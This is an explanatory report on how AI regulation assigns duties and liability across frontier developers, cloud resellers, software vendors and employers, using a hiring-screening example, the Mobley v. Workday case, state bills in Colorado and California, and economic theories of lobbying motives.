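# What AI deployers, cloud resellers and frontier developers want from regulation, and why

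## The companies in the AI supply chain and the records of what they ask for

The artificial intelligence (AI) supply chain is the series of companies between the training of an AI model and the people its output affects. A handful of firms train the most capable general-purpose models. Cloud companies rent out computing power and offer the models on their platforms, software companies build the models into products, and employers, banks, hospitals and schools use those products. Lawmakers in the American states, Congress and the European Union have spent several years deciding which of these firms should test an AI tool, warn people about it, keep records on it and pay when it does harm. The firms have given differing answers in public comments, hearings and letters.

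### One job application, four companies

Suppose a retail chain in Denver screens applicants for a sales job with hiring software it buys from an enterprise vendor, a company that sells software containing AI to other businesses. The vendor accesses the model behind the software through a cloud company's platform. The model was trained by a frontier developer, one of the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that train the most capable general-purpose models. The software gives one applicant a low score, and the retailer rejects them.

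The frontier developer knows what data went into the model and how the model performed in testing. It can retrain the model, restrict it or withdraw it. It has a contract with the cloud company, and the vendor usually has to accept its terms of use too. The developer has no dealings with the retailer and may never learn that the retailer exists, but its terms can still set conditions for the retailer's decision about the applicant. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in employment without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who reach its Claude models through cloud companies and resellers, as well as the end users of products that contain Claude.

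The cloud company has more direct access to prompts and answers than the frontier developer does. According to AWS's *Data retention*, part of the documentation for its model platform Bedrock, AWS does not pass customers' prompts or the model's answers to the company that made the model. For three recent Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), however, Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, so AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself. A customer that refuses cannot use those models unless it qualifies for an exemption. In the Denver example, the cloud company might therefore hold the text of the rejected application while the frontier developer holds nothing. But the cloud company could not repair a fault in another firm's model; it could only refuse service or stop offering the model. It has contracts with both the frontier developer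 and the vendor.

The vendor turns a general model into a tool for screening job applicants. It writes the instructions, decides which parts of an application count and converts the model's answer into a score. It may also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset). The vendor knows and can change all of this, but it knows only what the frontier developer chooses to disclose about the original training. Its contracts are with the cloud company and the retailer.

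The retailer knows the job and deals with the applicant, but may not know how the software produced the score. In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on a real hiring case, Chang (2026) points out that an employer using such software cannot inspect the vendor's proprietary decision rules or supervise them as they run. The employer can still end the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results, and overrule the software in a particular case. The applicant has no contract with the frontier developer, the cloud company or the vendor, and probably knows only the retailer's name.

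In the real case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's screening platform, and that all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. As Chang recounts, in July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that look neutral but fall harder on a protected group. The court kept those claims on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin read the software as "participating in the decisionmaking process" because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed some 1.1 billion processed applications in the case. According to the law firm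 FMG, a June 2026 ruling allowed further claims to proceed, including theories about disability. In all these rulings, the court decided whether the case could continue, not whether the software discriminated.

### Models and systems

Arguments about who should carry a duty often depend on the difference between a model and a system. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell business software, explains it in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a primer published as a position paper on 9 June 2026. A model is software that has learned from large amounts of data to recognise patterns, make predictions or generate content. It has no buttons, menus or workflow of its own. A system is the complete product, which combines one or more models with an interface, rules and safeguards. BSA compares the model to an engine and the system to the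 whole car. In the Denver example, the frontier developer made the model and the vendor made the system.

BSA then sorts the companies into developers, integrators and deployers. Developers create models, or whole systems that they sell or license. Integrators put a model into an application for other companies to use, sometimes after modifying it. Deployers use the finished tool for their own purposes. BSA says that a developer knows how it built the model but generally not how others use it, that an integrator knows what it changed but usually little about the training or the later use, and that a deployer knows the facts of the particular case. BSA therefore concludes that legal duties should fit a company's role.

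Integrators are a fairly recent addition to this scheme. An earlier BSA paper, *AI Developers and Deployers*, names only two roles in its title and illustrates them with a bank that buys software to sort loan applications. BSA reasoned that the software company knows the training data, but the bank approves or denies the loans and is best placed to assess whether its lending is fair. BSA's *Unpacking the AI Stack* (April 2025) treated integrators separately because applications that run on general-purpose models had spread, and new rules for those models risked covering the companies that build on them. BSA argued that a firm that makes routine modifications to someone else's model should not inherit the duties of the firm that trained it.

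The scheme describes the Denver example well, but it comes from an interested party and is weakest at the handover from vendor to customer. The bank in BSA's example appears to review the sorted pile before deciding. Mobley, however, alleges that many of his rejections came before anyone at the employer had opened his file. If a tool works this way, the vendor's design choices account for much of the decision, and the employer, which BSA considers best placed to review the output, cannot see the rules that produced it.

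### Two meanings of "developer"

The word "developer" causes confusion because its meaning varies between bills. In bills on consequential decisions (those that greatly affect a person's life, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing, school places or medical care), it usually means the company that sells the decision software. In bills on frontier models, it means the company that trains the model.

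Colorado has the best-known law on consequential decisions. Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the current version on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, replacing the state's 2024 AI act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a developer as a business that develops, sells, licenses or otherwise offers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision. The definition also covers the maker of a component intended or marketed for such technology, and anyone who deliberately modifies a general tool so that it becomes such technology. It excludes a company whose component ends up in a decision product without that company's actual knowledge.

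The Denver vendor is clearly a developer under this law, but the frontier developer most likely is not if it sold a general-purpose model and did not design it, market it or contract for its use in hiring. Every developer must describe the categories of training data to its customers, but only "to the extent known", which reflects how little a vendor may know about the model behind its own tool.

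California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, instead assigns duties according to the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the legal database AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a vendor that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model does not qualify. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The Denver vendor and the retailer have no duties as frontier developers under SB 53, regardless of how many applicants they reject.

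| Company in the example | BSA's term | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Developer | Usually outside, unless it intends or markets the model for such decisions | Frontier developer |
| Offers the model on its cloud platform | No separate term | Outside, unless it offers decision software | Outside, unless it trains a frontier model |
| Builds the hiring software | Integrator | Developer | Outside |
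| Rejects the applicant | Deployer | Deployer | Outside |

"Deploy" also has different meanings in different laws. Under California's SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, as the frontier developer does. In the earlier act of the Colorado General Assembly (2024), deploying a high-risk system meant using it, as the retailer does.

*Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation?* (Fischer, 2025) identifies "provider" and "deployer" as the two most important roles under the EU's AI Act. A company may hold these roles in relation to a system or to a general-purpose model, so "provider" covers both a company that makes a model and one that builds a system on it. This left unclear how much an integrator could alter a model before becoming the model's provider, and in April 2025 BSA asked European officials to set that threshold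 high.

The meaning of a company's letter depends on the bill's definitions. When a software vendor supports new duties for "developers", those duties would fall on the vendor itself under one bill but on other companies under another.

### Companies that hold several roles

The largest technology companies each belong in more than one row of the table. Google trains the Gemini models, sells access to its own and other firms' models through its cloud business, and puts Gemini into the office software it sells to companies. Amazon also trains models, and its cloud business resells models from Anthropic and others. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, trains some of its own, sells the Copilot assistants and owns LinkedIn, which sells recruiting tools. All three are very large employers, so they could also use the hiring software in the example.

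Contracts already separate these roles within a single company. OpenAI requires prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, but using a model to power an application's features does not by itself require approval. A company with both a cloud platform and an office suite could therefore need approval for the platform but not for the office suite. Such a company does not always make clear in a comment letter which of its businesses it has in mind.

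### The rules in dispute

Six kinds of rule account for most of the disagreement.

- An impact assessment is a documented review of an AI system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, and the dispute is over whether the vendor, its customer or both should have to write one. Colorado's 2024 act contained an annual requirement, which the 2026 law dropped, as Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189 Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* notes.
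- Liability rules settle whether the retailer or the vendor pays when the rejected applicant wins in court, and whether a contract between them may shift the cost.
- Safety duties require frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risks, publish those plans and report serious incidents.
- Compute thresholds determine which models come under the safety duties, according to the number of arithmetic operations in their training.
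- Cloud rules concern what a company that rents out computing power must know or report about its customers, and what it owes when it resells another firm's model.
- Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Trump administration has sought it for state AI laws, an effort that Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects with the worries about overregulation behind Colorado's rewrite.

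### What each kind of record can prove

A public comment is a company's written answer to an agency's request for views. It is dated, names the company, and often proposes wording, so it is the best evidence of exactly what the company wanted at that time. A company's silence on other subjects means little, because the agency chose the questions. The advantage of testimony at a legislative hearing is that lawmakers can ask about things the witness would have left out, though the prepared part is no more revealing than a letter.

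A company's letter on a bill gives its position on one version of the text, which may later change. California's SB 53, sponsored by Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, changed substantially between July and September 2025. The July version would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. By September legislators had removed that power, deleted a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly's September analysis. A company that opposed the July text may have had no objection to the September one, so the date of its letter matters as much as the content. The September explanation is good evidence that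 the opponents together won concessions, though it does little to show that any one company won a particular change.

Federal law requires regular lobbying reports that name the client, the amount of money involved, and the bills or issues on which lobbyists worked. These reports show that a company paid to influence a bill, but they do not have to reveal which side it took. They also do not break down the total by bill, so when a report lists many issues, a large total is little evidence of how much the company spent on any one of them. Some states also require lobbyists to state a position.

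A trade association's statement, such as the BSA primer, is sound evidence of the association's position but much weaker evidence of any particular member's. A member may have disagreed and lost the argument, may not care about the issue, or may pay another association that asks for something else. Attributing a position to a company requires the company's own words, or at least its signature.

Court filings and contracts can add to these records, but they need careful reading. Workday has argued that the ruling that let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law depended on a kind of deference to federal agencies that the Supreme Court abolished in 2024, as Chang describes. Workday made this argument to get a lawsuit dismissed, and it may not tell a legislature the same thing. OpenAI's demand for human review in employment decisions shows what it is willing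 to impose on customers by contract, but not whether it wants the law to impose the same duty.

Motive is the hardest thing to establish from these records. BSA's principle that duties should go to the company with the information and control to carry them out is reasonable, but it would also spare software vendors from answering for how others trained the model and how customers use the product. BSA may both believe the argument and benefit from it, and we can't tell from its papers which motivates it. There is better evidence of motive when a company keeps asking for a rule that would hurt its interests, or drops a principle once it starts to hurt them.

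## Why a company's place in the chain shapes the rules it prefers

One way to judge a company's motives is to work out what it would want if it cared only about money, and then compare that with what it asked for. A simple formula gives a rough answer:

net cost of a rule = compliance cost + (share of damages × expected damages) − (gain in customer trust + gain from burdens on rivals)

Compliance cost is the money and staff time a firm spends to comply with a rule, such as by writing an assessment, running tests or paying an auditor. Expected damages are the court awards, settlements and legal fees that all the firms in the chain together would pay in an average year, and the share is the part that falls on this firm. The gain in trust is the extra revenue from customers who buy more, or pay more, because the rule makes the product safer to buy. The gain from burdens on rivals is the extra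 profit a firm earns when a rule costs its competitors more than it costs the firm. A purely self-interested firm prefers the rule with the lowest net cost.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the vendor in the Denver example sells its hiring software to 400 employers. Under the first rule, every employer must write its own impact assessment each year for $40,000, so together they spend $16 million. Much of that work is repeated because all 400 are assessing the same software. Under the second rule, the vendor writes one assessment for $40,000 and each employer adds a $5,000 check of how it uses the tool locally. The total is $2.04 million, which is $13.96 million less.

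The vendor pays nothing for assessments under the first rule and $40,000 under the second, so on compliance cost alone it should prefer the first. But each employer saves $35,000 under the second rule, and the vendor can recover some of that by raising its price. An extra $100 per employer would cover the assessment. An assessment that covers 400 different employers would probably cost more than $40,000, but the second rule would still be cheaper overall as long as the assessment cost less than $14 million. The number of customers matters more than the cost of the assessment. If the vendor had built a custom tool for a single employer, the second rule would cost the two firms $45,000 instead of $40,000.

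To add liability, suppose expected damages are $8 million a year, or $20,000 per employer, and the vendor bears 10% of them under the first rule. Under the second rule, suppose the vendor can raise its price by $3,500 per employer because customers value a product that comes with an assessment. This price increase is the trust term in the formula. Legislators might decide that the firm that writes the assessment should also bear more of the damages, so the table shows the yearly change from the first rule for different vendor shares under the second.

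| Vendor's share of damages under the second rule | Vendor | Each employer | Vendor and employers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Gains $2.16 million | Gains $29,500 | Gain $13.96 million |
| 10% (unchanged) | Gains $1.36 million | Gains $31,500 | Gain $13.96 million |
| 27% | Breaks even | Gains $34,900 | Gain $13.96 million |
| 50% | Loses $1.84 million | Gains $39,500 | Gain $13.96 million |

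The vendor's preference reverses once its share passes 27%, while the employers prefer the second rule at every split. An employer would change its preference only if the second rule added more than $31,500 to its damages, and at these figures its total exposure is only $20,000. A vendor that asks for a duty to assess its products but opposes the liability attached to that duty is therefore acting consistently in its financial interest.

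### The cheapest cost avoider

A firm may want something different from what the law should give it. The usual economic approach to deciding what the law should do goes back to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents*, which made "cheapest cost avoider" a standard phrase. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on tort theory (the theory of civil wrongs such as negligence) in fifty years. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, reason that the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the law should put the cost on whoever can most easily bargain with the cheapest avoider to correct a mistake in who bears it.

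Which company can prevent a harm at the lowest cost depends on the fault. The frontier developer is probably best placed to correct a bias that comes from the training data. The vendor can most cheaply fix a scoring formula that gives too much weight to gaps in employment, and the retailer can most cheaply deal with a manager who accepts every score unread. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers controlled by different companies, and proposes that the company controlling the layer where a failure occurs should be liable for it. Under this proposal, a downstream company would not become responsible for layers it cannot control just because it was recorded as the owner of the finished system. The proposal is attractive in principle, but a court may find it hard to trace one low score to one layer.

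No single company knows enough to prevent every fault either, given the split in knowledge that BSA describes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that the firms that adapt a model for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that the developer is unlikely to foresee every modification others make.

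Each company can therefore correctly point to a risk that another company could avoid more cheaply. Calabresi and Melamed's fallback arguably favours putting the cost on the vendor, because it deals with the employers, the cloud company and the frontier developer. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) instead argues for making developers and deployers jointly liable, because many repairs need both of them and joint liability would give them a reason to cooperate. Under its proposal, developers could escape liability only if they disclosed enough about what went into the model.

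### Coase and the third steer

The table's last column never changes, however the firms divide the damages. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, explains why this might be true of legal rules in general. He imagines a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he must pay the farmer $3 to keep it. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he forgoes by keeping it. Either way, the third steer costs him $3, and he keeps it only if it earns him more. Coase concludes that when bargaining costs nothing, the law changes who pays whom, but the size of the herd is "independent of the legal position".

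The same reasoning applies to the hiring software. If a statute raised the vendor's share of damages from 10% to 50%, the vendor could charge each employer $8,000 more, or insist on an indemnity clause requiring the employer to cover the vendor's legal losses. Both sides would then be back where they started. If contracts can shift liability, why do companies fight over the statute?

### Why the statute still matters

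Coase calls costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", because firms have to find each other, negotiate, draw up contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. They will rearrange their legal rights only if the gain exceeds these costs. Suppose a better division of liability would save the vendor and an employer a combined $1,500 a year, but negotiating it would cost $2,000 a year. They would keep the statutory division, and across 400 such employers the forgone savings would total $600,000 a year.

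Bargaining is also harder when the vendor has many customers. Suppose the vendor could cut expected damages by $2 million by spending $300,000 to repair a fault. If it bore 10% of the damages, it would save only $200,000, so it would not make the repair. The employers would save $4,500 each and could easily pay for the repair together, but every employer benefits whether or not it contributes. Calabresi and Melamed count the cost of excluding such freeloaders among the costs of negotiating. The vendor might recover the expense by charging more for the repaired version, but only if employers could tell that it was safer. If the vendor bore 50% of the damages, it would save $1 million and make the repair without any bargaining.

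Companies also gain or lose money when the law changes who pays, even if nothing else changes. Coase accepts that the law alters the distribution of wealth. Companies that already trade with each other can eventually adjust their prices to offset this, but not during a fixed-price contract. If a law raised the vendor's share to 50% midway through a three-year contract, the vendor would bear an extra $3.2 million a year until renewal, which is enough on its own to justify a fair amount of lobbying.

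Bargaining power affects which companies can use a contract to avoid a legal rule. A vendor with hundreds of customers will usually offer a standard contract. A national bank may be able to change the liability terms, but a school district probably has to accept them. The stronger party can negotiate away a rule it dislikes, so it has good reason to defend freedom of contract, while the weaker party has more to gain from a rule that the contract cannot change. Most of these contracts are private, so it is hard to know how often AI vendors cap or shift their liability.

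The person harmed is not a party to any of these contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a contract can divide a loss between provider and deployer but does not allocate it to the person who suffers it. If the rejected applicant wins against the retailer, the retailer has to pay and then recover the money from the vendor under the indemnity clause, which is worth little if the vendor has gone bankrupt.

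Insolvency changes which liability rule is best. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models a dangerous product, such as a gun, whose user may injure someone else. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, they alone should be liable, because expecting to bear the cost of accidents leads them to take care and to pay extra for a safe product. If they cannot pay in full, they take too little care and manufacturers have too little reason to make the product safer. In the simplest version of the model, the best rule then makes the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

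But manufacturer liability can drive away harmless customers. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Out of every hundred buyers, 99 do no harm and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. Manufacturers that must cover the harm have to charge $13, so the harmless buyers leave, and the price rises to $310 for the dangerous buyer who remains. A frontier developer could make a similar argument against paying for its customers' misuse. That argument is weaker if the developer can tell careful customers from careless ones and charge them differently.

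Hay and Spier's case for user liability also assumes that buyers can observe how safe the product is. An employer often cannot inspect the vendor's decision rules, which is a reason to put some liability on the vendor even when the employer could pay. Hay and Spier leave open where the chain of responsibility should end. They ask whether the companies that supplied the fertiliser, diesel fuel and rental truck for Timothy McVeigh's Oklahoma City bombing should all have been liable. A similar question applies to frontier developers and cloud companies. They supply a general-purpose input and often have more money than the firms downstream, so they would be obvious targets under a rule that let injured people pursue whoever could pay.

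Finally, the law can forbid the bargain. Calabresi and Melamed call an entitlement "inalienable" if its holder may not sell it, and a ban on indemnity clauses treats liability similarly. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says that AI vendor contracts need immediate review because Colorado's new law voids clauses that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts. Where such a ban applies, firms can still adjust their prices but can't trade away the liability, so a favorable division of liability in the statute is worth more to them.

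### Raising rivals' costs

The last term in the formula comes from antitrust economics. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compare two ways for a dominant firm to hurt its competitors. It can sell at a loss until they give up, which is expensive and may not work, or it can raise their costs, which pays off immediately even if they all stay in business. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

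In their model, one large firm competes with many small ones. A costly rule leads the small firms to produce less, and the market price rises. The large firm gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. For example, suppose a rule adds $6 to the small firms' cost per unit and $2 to the large firm's. If the price rises by $4, the large firm earns $2 more on each unit. If the price rises by only $1 because customers are very sensitive to price, the large firm earns $1 less on each unit, and its support for the rule would need another explanation.

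Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that early work on this strategy concentrated on variable costs, which grow with every unit sold. Much of the cost of AI compliance is probably fixed, because a company may have to write a safety plan or an assessment only once, no matter how many customers it has. In the example, the vendor's $40,000 assessment comes to $100 per customer, while the same assessment would cost a start-up with four customers $10,000 per customer. This fixed cost may not change what the start-up charges for one more licence, but it may keep the start-up out of the market.

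The second rule therefore appeals to the large vendor because it saves the customers money and is harder on small competitors. If the vendor supports the rule, either motive would explain why.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle became interested in such mixed motives after he joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists publicly argue for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they profit when their legal competitors have to close for the day.

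Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the two groups can be told apart because Baptists care about the principle of a rule, while bootleggers care about its details. Bootleggers will support a ban on Sunday sales, for example, but not a ban on Sunday drinking. His main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups approved, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because the rule made cleaner western coal less attractive.

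Something similar might happen with AI. If a company calls for safety testing, it helps to look at who would have to do the tests, which companies would be exempt, and whether the company's existing tests would count. A company that cares only about the principle should be fairly flexible on these points. Flexibility is an imperfect sign, though, because a sincere company may also think that a badly designed rule would fail. A company may also change its public argument when the government changes, even if its interests stay the same. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by a former regulator, finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary dramatically between administrations.

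### Conviction, reputation and ideology

A company may also back a rule because its leaders believe in it, because they want to look responsible, or because of their general view of government. Yandle's example of the oil company Shell shows why these motives are hard to separate. In 1998 Shell left a coalition that opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Friends of the Earth attributed the decision to public pressure. But Shell's leadership was also promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, and gas stood to gain from limits on carbon emissions. Shell could have left to protect its reputation, to increase its profits, or because its leaders had changed their minds.

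Conviction about risk is the best explanation when a company accepts costs that bring it no advantage. It might take expensive precautions before any law requires them, or keep supporting a safety bill after an amendment exempts its smaller rivals. A company concerned about its reputation should support regulation more in public than in private negotiations over amendments, and its support should grow after a widely reported accident. If ideology shapes a company's position, that position should depend on who runs the company. Two frontier developers with similar costs but different leaders would then disagree, and each would probably take consistent positions even on rules that barely affect it. Yandle himself did not think interests explained everything. He credited individual officials, including Alfred Kahn at the Civil Aeronautics Board, with a real influence on deregulation.

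The most useful evidence may come from companies that change their place in the chain. A software vendor that starts training its own frontier models takes on new costs but often keeps the same leaders and beliefs. If it soon asks for different rules, self-interest is the most likely reason. Comparing frontier developers with vendors is less reliable, because people who worry about AI catastrophes may be more likely to found or join a frontier developer.

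The cost formula could also become impossible to disprove, because almost any support for a costly rule can be put down to customer trust. It is fairer to leave out trust unless customers clearly pay for it, and to see how much compliance costs, damages and burdens on rivals explain by themselves.

### Predictions

If self-interest is the main influence, companies should take roughly these positions:

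- On impact assessments, vendors with many similar customers will support a duty to assess their own products, but not if it brings much more liability. Employers, banks, hospitals and schools will want the vendors to do most of the work.
- On liability, vendors and their customers will each try to move damages onto the other. The richest companies will resist joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of the firms responsible.
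- On safety duties, frontier developers will accept rules that match what they already do and oppose rules that expose them to new lawsuits. Vendors will raise few objections as long as the duties do not reach companies that only build on a model.
- On compute thresholds, companies just below the line will oppose lowering it. Companies well above it will oppose exemptions for their smaller competitors.
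- On cloud rules, cloud companies will oppose duties to investigate their customers or answer for other firms' models. Frontier developers without a cloud business will object less, unless the cost reaches them through higher prices.
- On federal preemption, companies that sell in many states will want one national rule in place of many state ones, and will want it more if it is lenient. Organisations that operate in a single state will care much less.

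## Impact assessments and the software vendors who asked for them

In 2023 and early 2024, several large software vendors asked American lawmakers to require impact assessments of AI tools that make consequential decisions. Workday contributed to one such bill, California's AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The 2024 bill never became law, but its text is detailed enough to show how an assessment would work from start to finish.

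### How an assessment of the hiring tool would work

Suppose the Denver retailer also hires in California, and the state had passed AB 2930 as it stood in June 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) sets out that version. Its impact assessment duty would cover any tool that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that it could change the outcome. The hiring software would qualify even if a manager read every score before deciding. The vendor would have to write an assessment before offering the software to customers, repeat it every year, and write another as soon as feasible after any update that materially changed the software's uses or results.

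The vendor describes what the software is for, what scores it produces and how they feed into a hiring decision. It lists the kinds of personal information the software processes and explains how it checked that the scores are valid and relevant to the job. It also analyzes whether the software might discriminate against a protected group, which is harder. One common test compares selection rates. If the software recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, though a low ratio alone does not prove discrimination.

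The vendor then gives the retailer the results, along with the software's known limitations, the type of data behind it and the technical information the retailer needs to meet its own duties. The vendor can withhold trade secrets.

The retailer's assessment covers what the vendor cannot see. The retailer records whether it uses the software as the vendor intended, how that use might harm protected groups, and whether a less discriminatory method would work. If the vendor designed the score to rank applicants for interview, but the retailer automatically rejects everyone below 60, the retailer has to record that difference. AB 2930 would have let the retailer skip the assessment before first use if it left the software unmodified, used it only as intended and received the vendor's documents. It would apparently still have had to do the yearly assessment. The bill would have exempted employers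 with fewer than 55 workers unless their tools had affected more than 999 people in the previous year.

Few outsiders would see the full impact assessment. Applicants would get a notice before the decision, with a summary of the latest assessment. The public would get only a general policy on the kinds of tools each company uses or sells and how it manages the risk of discrimination. The California Privacy Protection Agency could demand the full assessment within 30 days and pass it to prosecutors or the state's Civil Rights Department, but nobody could obtain it through a public records request.

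If an assessment identified a reasonable risk of discrimination, the retailer would have to stop using the software, or the vendor stop offering it, until the company had reduced the risk. The vendor would be assessing its own product, so an honest finding of risk would halt its sales. A company that failed to submit an assessment could be fined up to $10,000 for each day the software was used, although the bill gave companies 45 days to correct a violation. Discrimination could bring a further penalty of $25,000 per violation.

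### From a voluntary framework to a request for legislation

Much of this procedure resembles the *Confronting Bias* framework, which BSA published in June 2021 for voluntary use. BSA's vice president for global policy, Aaron Cooper, explained the framework to a congressional task force that October, in testimony filed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*. The framework contains more than 50 statements for a company to work through, most of them part of an impact assessment. Under it, companies should record the target variable (what the software tries to predict), where their training data came from, how they will measure bias and who will monitor the system after release.

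To show why the target variable matters, Cooper described an algorithm that hospitals used to identify patients in need of urgent care. It treated past healthcare costs as a measure of future need. Black patients historically had less access to care, so their costs were lower and they received lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. An assessment that made the developer justify its target variable might have exposed the problem before any hospital bought the software.

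In 2021 Cooper called the framework a playbook, but in September 2023 BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, told a Senate subcommittee that best-practice documents "are not enough, and legislation is needed" (*Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, 2023). She asked Congress to require companies to run risk-management programmes, assess high-risk uses of AI every year and publicly certify that they had done both. She defined high-risk uses as those that determine whether someone is eligible for things like a job, a loan, housing or health care.

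In a second *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023), before a House subcommittee that October, Espinel urged legislators not to apply the civil rights section of a federal privacy bill to service providers. She feared that it could make a software company responsible for a customer's discriminatory decision even if the company had no way of knowing what data the customer had used. BSA was therefore asking for a duty to assess while resisting liability for customers' decisions, as one would expect from self-interested vendors with many customers.

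Workday, a BSA member, had made a similar request that June in *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023). Workday recommended that both the company that makes a high-risk tool and the company that uses it carry out assessments. But it wanted the rules to distinguish tools that replace a human decision from tools that advise "an informed human" who remains in control, and it did not want lawmakers to require third-party audits yet.

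### Why a vendor would ask for the duty

Espinel's main public argument was that businesses will buy AI only if they trust that its makers developed it responsibly. This fits BSA's members, who sell mostly to other businesses. Workday also had a particular reason to reassure its customers, since the Mobley lawsuit was four months old when Workday's paper came out. But neither Espinel nor Workday offered evidence of how much more buyers would pay for an assessed product, so it is hard to give this argument much weight.

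There is better evidence that the duty would have been cheap for them. European data protection law already required impact assessments for risky uses of personal data, and Espinel counted three American states with similar requirements and more on the way. A company that sells in those places already has staff and templates for the job. Workday had also helped develop a voluntary risk-management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and was building it into its own procedures. It then asked the federal government to require the same framework of any vendor selling high-risk AI tools to the government. Workday reported more than 10,000 customers. If they all used the hiring tool, the illustrative $40,000 assessment from the previous section would cost less than $4 per customer.

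Workday argued against audits because nobody had agreed on technical standards for auditing AI and no binding professional standards governed the auditors. It pointed out that 23 state attorneys general had also called for independent standards. The objection is fair, because two auditors with different methods could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. Workday said an advantage of impact assessments was that they "do not rely on still-nascent technical standards." But if experts have not agreed how to measure bias, that is a reason for caution about both audits and impact assessments, because a company that assesses its own product has at least as much freedom to choose a flattering method as an outside auditor does.

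Low cost and control over the result explain Workday's request for impact assessments better than trust does. Workday may well have believed that assessments reduce discrimination, but it was also asking for the form of oversight it could carry out itself.

### Workday's template and the "controlling factor"

As well as publishing a paper, Workday drafted a model bill. In The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, Suzanne Smalley compares a confidential draft of it with bills introduced in early 2024. Central parts of the draft closely resembled bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

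Similar wording alone does not prove that Workday supplied the text of a bill, since legislators copy from one another. There is stronger evidence of its involvement in three states. Connecticut's James Maroney told The Record that he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Clyde Shavers of Washington said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. In California, Bauer-Kahan's press release quoted Chandler Morse, Workday's top lobbyist, saying that the company was "pleased to have contributed" to AB 2930. Workday denied lobbying on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. The wording may have reached those states through a multi-state group of legislators that Maroney convened and a Workday executive addressed.

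Critics focused on one line that appeared, with slight variations, in bills in at least six states. It limited the rules to tools that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law." He argued that no company would admit that software controlled its hiring, and that nobody could easily prove otherwise without an independent audit. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital rights group, added that an employer that considered itself exempt would not even have to tell workers about the tool. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the model bill gave workers no right to sue.

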